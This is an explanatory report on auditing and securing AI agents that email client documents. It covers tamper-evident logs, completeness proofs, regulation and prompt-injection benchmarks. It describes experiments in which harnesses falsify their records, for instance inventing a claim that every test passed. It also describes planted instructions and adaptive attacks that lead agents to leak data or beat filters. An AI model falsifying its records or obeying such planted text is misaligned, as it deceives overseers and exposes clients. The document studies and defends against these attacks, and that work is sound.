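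The outside copy protects only the records that existed when the other party received it. If the firm sends a fingerprint every hour, an attacker who takes control at 2:50 can rewrite everything recorded since 2:00. After 2:50, the attacker can also write false records with valid fingerprints. Sending fingerprints more often leaves fewer past records open to rewriting but doesn't prevent new false ones.

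An operator might also show a client a record that was never in the log. The client could check the record against the chain, but would need every later link, possibly hundreds of thousands. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the firm supplies one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. A log of a million records needs about 20 fingerprints, since 2²⁰ is roughly 1.05 million. The client can't read other clients' records from them. The proof is reliable only if the client got the root from someone the operator doesn't control.

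*Agent Flight Recorder* builds a tree for every 100 records and includes the previous root in each new one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. With the trees, the test also detected changes to the last record. This assumes the attacker cannot replace the stored roots.

An operator in a dispute could instead keep two logs and show a different one to each side. Each log is valid by itself, so the chains and trees caught none of ten such forks. Public anchoring caught all ten, because the recorder publishes each root on a blockchain, where anyone can compare it with the log they received. Only the 32-byte root and a link to the previous one become public. For 100,000 records, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network, but the dollar cost will vary with fees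 and currency prices.

Anchoring is mainly useful when the two sides have no intermediary they both trust. A law firm and its client could name a timestamping service in their contract, which would probably be cheaper and simpler. Neither method preserves the records, so if the firm loses them, the published root proves only that a log existed.

The computing overhead is small. On a simulated workload, the full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one record in 100 took roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to seal a batch and sign its root. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for a whole authorization decision, including the database writes.

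A firm has to decide whether an action should wait until its record is saved. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* requires hash-linked logs but forbids logging from blocking the critical path. This keeps a slow log from stopping the agent, but a crash could leave an action without a record unless the layer has already saved the record to durable storage. The firm should save the record before the agent sends an email that can't be recalled.

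### A valid log with missing actions

All these measures protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the records since the recorder wrote them. A log is complete if it records every relevant action. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because a recorder cannot log an action that never reaches it.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an auditor can check the records that agent harnesses write. In one test, a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Zhao (2026) cites this test in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

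The researchers modified aider, a programming harness, to falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's first reply, and in the other 14 it added a passage the model never wrote, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered the record as the harness wrote it.

The outside log, which the researchers call a ledger, recorded activity at two points that the harness couldn't avoid. One part logged every message between the harness and the model, and the other logged the programs that ran and the files that changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission from the record, and anything found only in the record was a fabrication or an alteration. The comparison flagged none of 28 honest aider records.

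The test's design guaranteed that the chain would fail, and the researchers already knew which records were false. A later test is better evidence for the ledger because Dai and colleagues fixed all their checking rules before running three harnesses with a model from a different company. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

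In an earlier test, the ledger exposed 109 of 115 alterations, but it also raised false alarms on 37 of the 115 unaltered records under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. The false alarms fell to one with exceptions they added after reading some of the records. In a test against a model that knew the rules, 35 of 100 fabrications passed the original check. A repaired version caught all 50 fabrications in the second round.

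Records can be incomplete even when nobody has attacked the system. SWE-agent, another programming harness, sometimes rejects a model's reply, for example when the reply contains several tool calls at once. It then records neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and there was no sign in those records that anything was missing. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

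Careful reading detects altered records less reliably than comparison with a second record. Three language models read 115 altered records and 115 clean ones. Two of them noticed 49% of the alterations, and the third noticed 85% but also called 42% of the clean records altered. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37%. A reader may understand what a run was about and still not notice that somebody has changed its record. When the same models read unaltered records, they correctly named the software defect that the agent was trying to fix in 74 to 91% of runs.

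The ledger needs both its log of messages and its log of programs. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the false result also entered the log of messages. The log of programs still contained the test's failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The remaining weakness is that the operator could rewrite the ledger. Comparing the ledger with the model provider's own records can reveal such changes. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This check works only if the provider keeps copies and makes them available.

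None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Their experiments covered five programming harnesses and tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works for an office agent over weeks. For the firm's emails, however, the mail gateway already provides a second record.

### One claim and three records

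Zhao's method starts with the claim that an organisation makes about its agent. In the example, a firm's agent emails documents from a legal matter, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this as it stands, because it names no period, policy or record. Zhao calls a claim auditable if four things are settled before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy and its version
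- the actions and the period covered
- the records that the auditor needs, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The revised claim is that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant beforehand, naming the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. This is a form of effect binding, although one grant may cover several documents for the same recipient. The revised claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments.

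Three parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. The auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** at least one email in the period broke the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the log of grants must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence covers every email in the period, and each one complied.
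- **Undecidable:** the evidence establishes neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Settings only: the agent may email any address, and an approval step is switched on | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't record emails |
| An email on 4 March: all three logs agree, and the user approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied, but the claim depends on all the others too |
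| An email to a press address on 6 March: the user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the complete log of grants has no matching entry | The email broke the policy, so the whole claim is contradicted |
| An email with no grant in any surviving record; the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails and passes verification, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

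The email to the press address is enough to decide the matter, regardless of what happened with the others. The agent's log contains a confirmation, but it came from the agent's own interface, and the policy requires a grant from the server. The evidence doesn't establish what the user meant by clicking.

The lost log is a failure of record-keeping, which Zhao would report separately rather than treat as proof of a violation. This is fair to the firm but gives it an incentive to lose inconvenient logs. A firm that wants clients to trust its claims could accept a stricter rule that counts an email without a surviving grant against the firm.

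Zhao invented the case as a teaching example and did not test the method on a working agent. The method is useful in practice because each undecidable verdict reveals something to fix. For example, if the gateway recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent the fourth email.

### Why signatures cannot prove completeness

Zhao also proves that no signature on the agent's own log can support the claim. In one hypothetical March, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of its log.

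The agent's log is the same in both versions, so the signatures, the hash chain and any fingerprint held by an outside party are the same too. An auditor who reads only that log must therefore reach the same verdict in both. Only "undecidable" avoids an error, because "supported" would be wrong in the version with email *c* and "contradicted" would be wrong in the version without it.

The proof assumes that the agent, or the team that runs it, may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can do both. The proof's conclusion about the signed log would still hold if actions could also be invented, because the two versions of March would still be possible.

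An auditor can tell the two versions apart using the gateway's log, which contains email *c* in only one of them. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that would reveal any violation and that the audited party doesn't write. One email and a complete log of grants can be enough to contradict the claim.

The gateway's log is complete only if every email has to pass through the gateway, a condition known as complete mediation. An upload by a script that opens its own connection would be missing from both logs. A kernel-level record can help to show whether any traffic bypassed the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, hardware-backed proof that the gateway is running unmodified software, which would make it harder for an operator to switch off the recording unnoticed.

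The firm can apply the argument without new cryptography. A team that doesn't run the agent should keep the gateway's log, and somebody should regularly compare it with the agent's log, looking for entries in either one that are missing from the other.

### What the law and draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this requirement and the human-oversight rules in Article 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

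Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the logs. Zhao notes that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and Bindschaedler and colleagues add that it doesn't require cryptographic protection. A provider might therefore meet the requirement with a log that only the harness writes, even though such a log couldn't show that every action was recorded.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a more specific draft on how agents should prove their identity and authority. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), the July version, requires durable, tamper-evident logs that let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority. Each deployment must record at least:

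- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or other remedy, and its cause

The list doesn't include the action's arguments, so a log could meet its requirements by recording that the layer allowed the agent to send an email, without naming the recipient. Zhao recommends adding the arguments, along with a second writer for every class of serious action. The draft also leaves each organisation to define its own policies and what counts as compliance.

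An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the status page for Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026). Zhao found the same gap in the replacement, which is still a draft and creates no legal duty.

Individual contributors have proposed other formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a hash-chained log with optional signatures and presents it as a response to the AI Act. By Zhao's argument, such a log protects the integrity of the records but cannot show that they are complete. Another draft submitted to the IETF sets stricter requirements, including that omissions be detectable and that outsiders be able to verify the evidence without the operator's cooperation.

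### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

An audit log of emails contains names, addresses and sometimes the messages themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but deleting a record from a hash chain looks the same as tampering. The AI Act does not remove this conflict, because its Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR in force apart from narrow exceptions (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

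Systems usually keep personal details out of the audit chain so that they can be erased without breaking it. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers each decision and a fingerprint of the content, while the database stores the content separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the content, keeps the record of the decision and adds a record of the erasure, and the chain still verifies.

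*Agent Flight Recorder* can erase content by destroying the key that decrypts it. Each record has its own key, but the software can recalculate that key from the key for its batch, so the firm has to destroy or replace the batch key. In the published design, the batch key comes from a master secret, so a firm that keeps the secret can recreate the keys it has destroyed. A firm that relies on this method should generate each batch key independently.

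Even then, the remaining data may identify someone. A record showing that the agent wrote to a particular client at a particular time can be personal data even without the message. Short, predictable content is also easy to recover from its fingerprint, because anyone can hash a list of known email addresses and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing, and deleting that value along with the content, prevents this. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies the GDPR. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily the remaining data can be linked to a person.

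Erasure also destroys evidence. Once the firm has erased the recipient's address from its March records, an auditor can no longer check whether the email went to counsel. The firm should therefore decide in advance which fields its claims depend on and how long clients may dispute them, then keep only those fields for that period. It can often erase the full text of a message much earlier than the recipient, the attachment's fingerprint and the grant.

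## How robustness is tested and what the numbers mean

An audit record can settle whether an email in March broke the firm's policy. Before the firm gives an agent access to client folders, it also needs to know how the layer will hold up against attacks that nobody has tried on it yet. Vendors and researchers answer that question with very different kinds of evidence. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

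| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A table matching threats to controls | The designers have considered each listed threat | Whether any of the controls work |
| Unit tests | The code handles the cases its author chose | Cases the author did not think of |
| A fixed benchmark | How often a known set of attacks succeeds | Attackers who change their approach |
| Adaptive red teaming | Attackers can break the defence, or a stated amount of effort failed to | Attackers with more skill, time or money |
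| Independent reproduction | The result does not depend on the original team | Anything the original test did not measure |
| Proof under stated assumptions | No case that meets the assumptions breaks the property | Whether the deployed system meets them |

The threat table in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) pairs seven kinds of attacker with suitable defences. Against someone who controls a web page or email that the agent may read, it lists five defences: labels showing where data came from, lists of approved sources, isolation of outside text, filtering and least privilege. A firm can use such a table to find threats it has overlooked, but not to choose among the five defences, because the table contains no success rates.

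The order is only rough. A proof gives the most certainty, but it may cover very little. The proof in *LEANGUARD*, for example, would also hold for a policy that let the agent email anyone. Reproducing a result makes it more reliable, but doesn't make the original test any harder to pass.

### What AgentDojo measures

Many of the attack success rates that researchers quote for agent defences come from AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, released it with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and data. As *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) explains, some of the data contains placeholders where the tester inserts an attack. A security case pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as stealing credit card data:

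| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack messaging | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has three main measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the same share with an attack present. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

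Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards, for example to see whether money has moved, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. This is more reliable than asking a language model to judge the run. The benchmark also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether the agent is capable of it. Hofer and colleagues count more than 900 combinations of task and attack, so results from different years may not cover the same cases.

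Suppose a defence stops all 629 attacks in the original set. The formula for an agent's clean record applies here too. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate p consistent with the result is:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.5%

So attacks that work once in 200 attempts could still, with some luck for the defender, produce a perfect score.

Even this bound is too optimistic, because it treats the cases as independent. They reuse the same 97 tasks and 27 goals, and a standard run presents every goal in the same fixed wording. If success depended only on the attacker's goal, there would be just 27 independent trials, and the bound would be about 10.5%. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the set, so a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

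Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues described their attacks as relatively simple in 2024, and tests using those attacks have since become less informative. Li and colleagues chose older models for their main comparison of defences because developers have probably trained newer ones on the standard attack wording. A low score for a recent model may therefore mean only that it was trained on that wording.

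### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Researchers had already learned this lesson in image recognition, where many published defences against doctored images looked strong until attackers adapted to them. *AutoDojo* reports that researchers in 2020 broke thirteen such defences, even though the developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

The same pattern appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's safety rules, and prompt injection. All twelve worked at the level of the model, through special prompts, extra training, filters or hidden test phrases. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could study a defence, learn from each attempt and use a lot of computing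 power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The same study included a competition with over 500 human participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset. An automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios.

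The models tested are more than a year old, so these results don't measure how current products perform. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Some of the automated attacks also had access to a filter's confidence scores, which an outsider would rarely have. The researchers didn't test any system that restricts an agent's actions in code, such as Progent or CaMeL.

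The study shows that a defence can withstand every attack in a test set and still be vulnerable to others. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in an evaluation never proves it robust, as Anderson wrote about break-in teams in 1972. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### An independent test of Progent

An adaptive attack on Progent can target the language model that writes and updates its rules. Progent's developers tried such attacks and reported success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a different model and their own attack.

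The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. Progent's developers had used the much stronger GPT-4o. The test paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites with every attacker goal, for 160 cases in total. It left out the travel suite because the small model got stuck in very long loops. Each condition was run three times. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template designed to make the rule-writing model permit the harmful action.

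| Average of three runs (%) | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Tasks completed under attack, banking | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| Tasks completed under attack, Slack | 47.5 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
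| Tasks completed under attack, office work | 56.3 | 28.5 | 27.1 |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

Progent reduced average attack success to about a sixth of its former level, but the agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks instead of 45.2%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The adaptive attack succeeded slightly less often than the fixed one.

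That last result is weak evidence about Progent, because no attack in the office suite worked even without it. An attack succeeds only if the agent follows the planted text, the agent is capable of the action, and the layer lets the action through. Progent deserves credit only when it stops an action the agent would otherwise have completed. In a representative run from the office suite, the model read the planted text and went on answering the user's question. Even when asked directly, it could achieve only three of the six attack goals there.

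The adaptive attack may have failed for a similar reason. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They did not run the adaptive attack against the agent without Progent, which would have taken little extra work, so they can't tell how much of the 2.6% is due to a strong defence and how much to a weak attack.

The results varied little between the three runs, but this is only modest reassurance because every run used the same tasks and attacks, with the agent's randomness set to zero. The runs therefore measure repeatability but don't test whether the result holds for other tasks or attacks. Narisetty and colleagues call their result one small data point. They also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, which gives them a reason to hope the result holds.

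### Stronger attacks and harder tasks

*AutoDojo* provides a much better test. Its software uses a language model to write new attacks over six rounds, learning only how many attempts succeeded in each round. The researchers tested ten defences on five models, using 389 cases from the banking, Slack and travel suites. Two of the models illustrate the range:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: attack success, fixed / adaptive (%) | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed (%) | DeepSeek-v4-Flash: attack success, fixed / adaptive (%) | DeepSeek-v4-Flash: tasks completed (%) |
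|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 / 52.4 | 66.7 | 22.6 / 16.5 | 89.5 |
| PIGuard, a filter | 0.0 / 28.0 | 43.9 | 0.0 / 10.5 | 45.6 |
| Progent | 8.2 / 7.7 | 63.2 | 2.8 / 4.6 | 78.9 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 / 6.4 | 49.1 | 1.3 / 2.8 | 59.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 / 0.0 | 26.3 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 38.6 |

The filter stopped every fixed attack but let some adaptive ones through. The systems that restrict actions kept most of their protection. Across all five models, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.5 to 7.7% of the time against Progent and at most 1.8% against CaMeL. This is reasonably good evidence that limits enforced in code are harder to beat than filters, and the tests used stronger models and attacks than Narisetty and colleagues did.

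The attack success rates for Progent are still lower bounds. To save money, the researchers developed the attacks against a version with a different rule-writing model from the one in the final test. They also required every reported adaptive attack to be newly written, which is why the adaptive rate is sometimes below the fixed one. A real attacker would use whichever type of attack worked better. The paper gives single estimates with no error ranges, so small differences between defences are not meaningful.

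Every test also needs an undefended baseline. Without any defence, the fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases, so a vendor could add a useless product to that model and advertise a near-perfect score.

Attack success also depended on how much the user had left open. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and its details, and in 54.2% where the user had told the agent to do whatever some outside text asked. Progent mostly avoided this pattern, but with DeepSeek-v4-Flash it let through 5 of the 24 attacks on these open-ended requests, and those 24 came from only four tasks.

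AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' benchmark of open-ended tasks, has 560 security cases. Its attacks are fixed, so it tests usefulness better than security. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 53.3% to 6.7% with GPT-4o and from 51.7% to 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the apparent security probably comes from the agent being able to do very little for anyone, including an attacker.

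A defence's measured robustness can depend heavily on the test. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign is about 2% on AgentDojo, 9% on AgentDyn and 96% under the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

### One attempt or a hundred

A published rate is often for a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. A stranger who can get one document into the client's folder can probably get ten in. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

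Anthropic reported a 4.7% success rate per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5, along with figures for repeated attempts:

| Attempts | Prediction if attempts are independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The gap at 100 attempts arises because attempts are not independent. Some targets are harder than others, and after a failure, an attacker often tries something similar. A simple mixture fits the figures well. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%, the expected success rates are 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100. Other explanations would fit too, and a target that survives 100 attempts might still be breached on the next. But the mixture shows why a firm should test repeated attempts directly rather than calculate its long-run risk from a single-attempt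 rate.

Accounts differ on which test Anthropic used to measure these rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks, while Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to adaptive attacks on programming agents. Anthropic's report on the model lists a Gray Swan benchmark and adaptive tests separately.

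The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. The programming result alone would therefore badly understate the risk for an agent that works through a graphical interface.

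Newer models resist attacks much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of planted instructions.

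This is real progress, and it makes some of the older percentages obsolete. But by the same arithmetic, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%. The 2.0% can be compared directly with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after 10 attempts only if both tests used the same attacks.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

Vendors often argue that an attack would have to beat several layers at once. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks:

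P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

A firm can't work out how many attacks will get past two layers from each layer's miss rate alone. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks (10% × 10%) get past both. If the second layer misses half of what gets past the first, 5% get past both. If the same attacks beat both layers, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing.

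In Anthropic's August 2026 coding study, human testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the guard model missed. They would have refused about 16 if their decisions had been independent of the guard's. The commands the guard missed tended to look harmless to people too.

An adaptive attacker makes the problem worse by searching for inputs that beat every layer at once. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters did not stop their attacks. Two guard models with similar training are therefore a poor pair. A list of permitted recipients and a guard that reads the covering note are a better pair because they fail for different reasons. Even then, the miss rates multiply only for attacks that both layers could stop. If the agent reveals another client's affairs in a note to counsel, the list permits the recipient, so only the guard can stop the note.

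A firm can measure the overlap by sending the same attacks to both layers and recording each layer's verdict. Production logs can't be used for this because the second layer never receives what the first has blocked.

### A test plan for the firm

In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework for evaluating AI systems, which, Zhao reports, warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". Zhao illustrates the problem with a benchmark for finding agents that have more permissions than their task needs. A set of detection rules scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every agent scored 0.601. On two of the six data sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. On another source, a rule that looked only at the order of items in each file scored 1.000, so a high score there reflects how the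 data was built.

Zhao therefore asks evaluators to name the exact system and version tested, compare the result on each data source with a trivial baseline, and pin the software versions so that others can repeat the evaluation. For a governance layer, the trivial baseline is one that blocks every action, which gives it a perfect security score but means it completes no work.

The firm could start with the precise claim that, under version 3 of the policy, text planted in one document cannot make the agent send the contract to anyone but counsel. It would then test this claim on a copy of the system, using invented contracts and mail addresses that the firm controls.

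| What to measure | How the firm tests it | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | The tester controls one document, has read the policy and learns whether each attempt worked; a separate exercise adds an administrator's login | What the tester knew, could change and could spend |
| Coverage | Scripted actions try every route to files, tools and the network while a separate sensor records their effects | Routes that reached no check |
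| Attack success | Planted text tries to send the contract to a stranger, send counsel an old draft or give its terms to the courier | Success for each goal after 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Lost utility | The agent does the same ordinary work with the layer on and off, including "do whatever counsel's email asks" | Tasks completed and cost per task |
| Approval load | Staff handle a normal week of requests, including a few planted ones they should refuse | Requests per person per day, and the share of planted ones refused |
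| Delay | The firm times each check in normal use and under heavy load | The median, the slowest 1%, and what happens to an email when a check times out |

Coverage comes first because the attack success rate at the mail gateway is irrelevant if a script can upload the contract without reaching any check. Toyoda and colleagues' coverage experiment provides a method for testing coverage.

The firm should run every attack both with the layer on and with it off. An attack that fails both times is no evidence that the layer works. The firm should use the mail server's record to judge whether an attack succeeded, since the agent's own account may be wrong. To support a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed, the firm needs 299 cases without a single success, and these must be independent cases rather than rewordings of one attack.

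The firm should also decide before testing which results would stop the launch, because limits set afterwards tend to end up close to whatever the system achieved. One disclosure to a stranger might be reason enough to stop, while the firm could accept a 10% loss of completed tasks.

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends adaptive red teaming before a high-risk system goes into use, then monitoring of attack success and a process for fixing the weaknesses it reveals. After any change to the policy, tools, harness, guard or model, the firm should repeat its tests, including an automatic test that replays attacks that once worked. Passing the automatic test shows only that those attacks are still blocked, so the firm also needs a tester who writes new ones.

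A firm can easily overlook a change of model, because the supplier can make it without anyone at the firm changing the governance layer. In the *AutoDojo* tests, the same fixed attacks succeeded against undefended agents in 0.3% to 58.6% of cases, depending only on the model.
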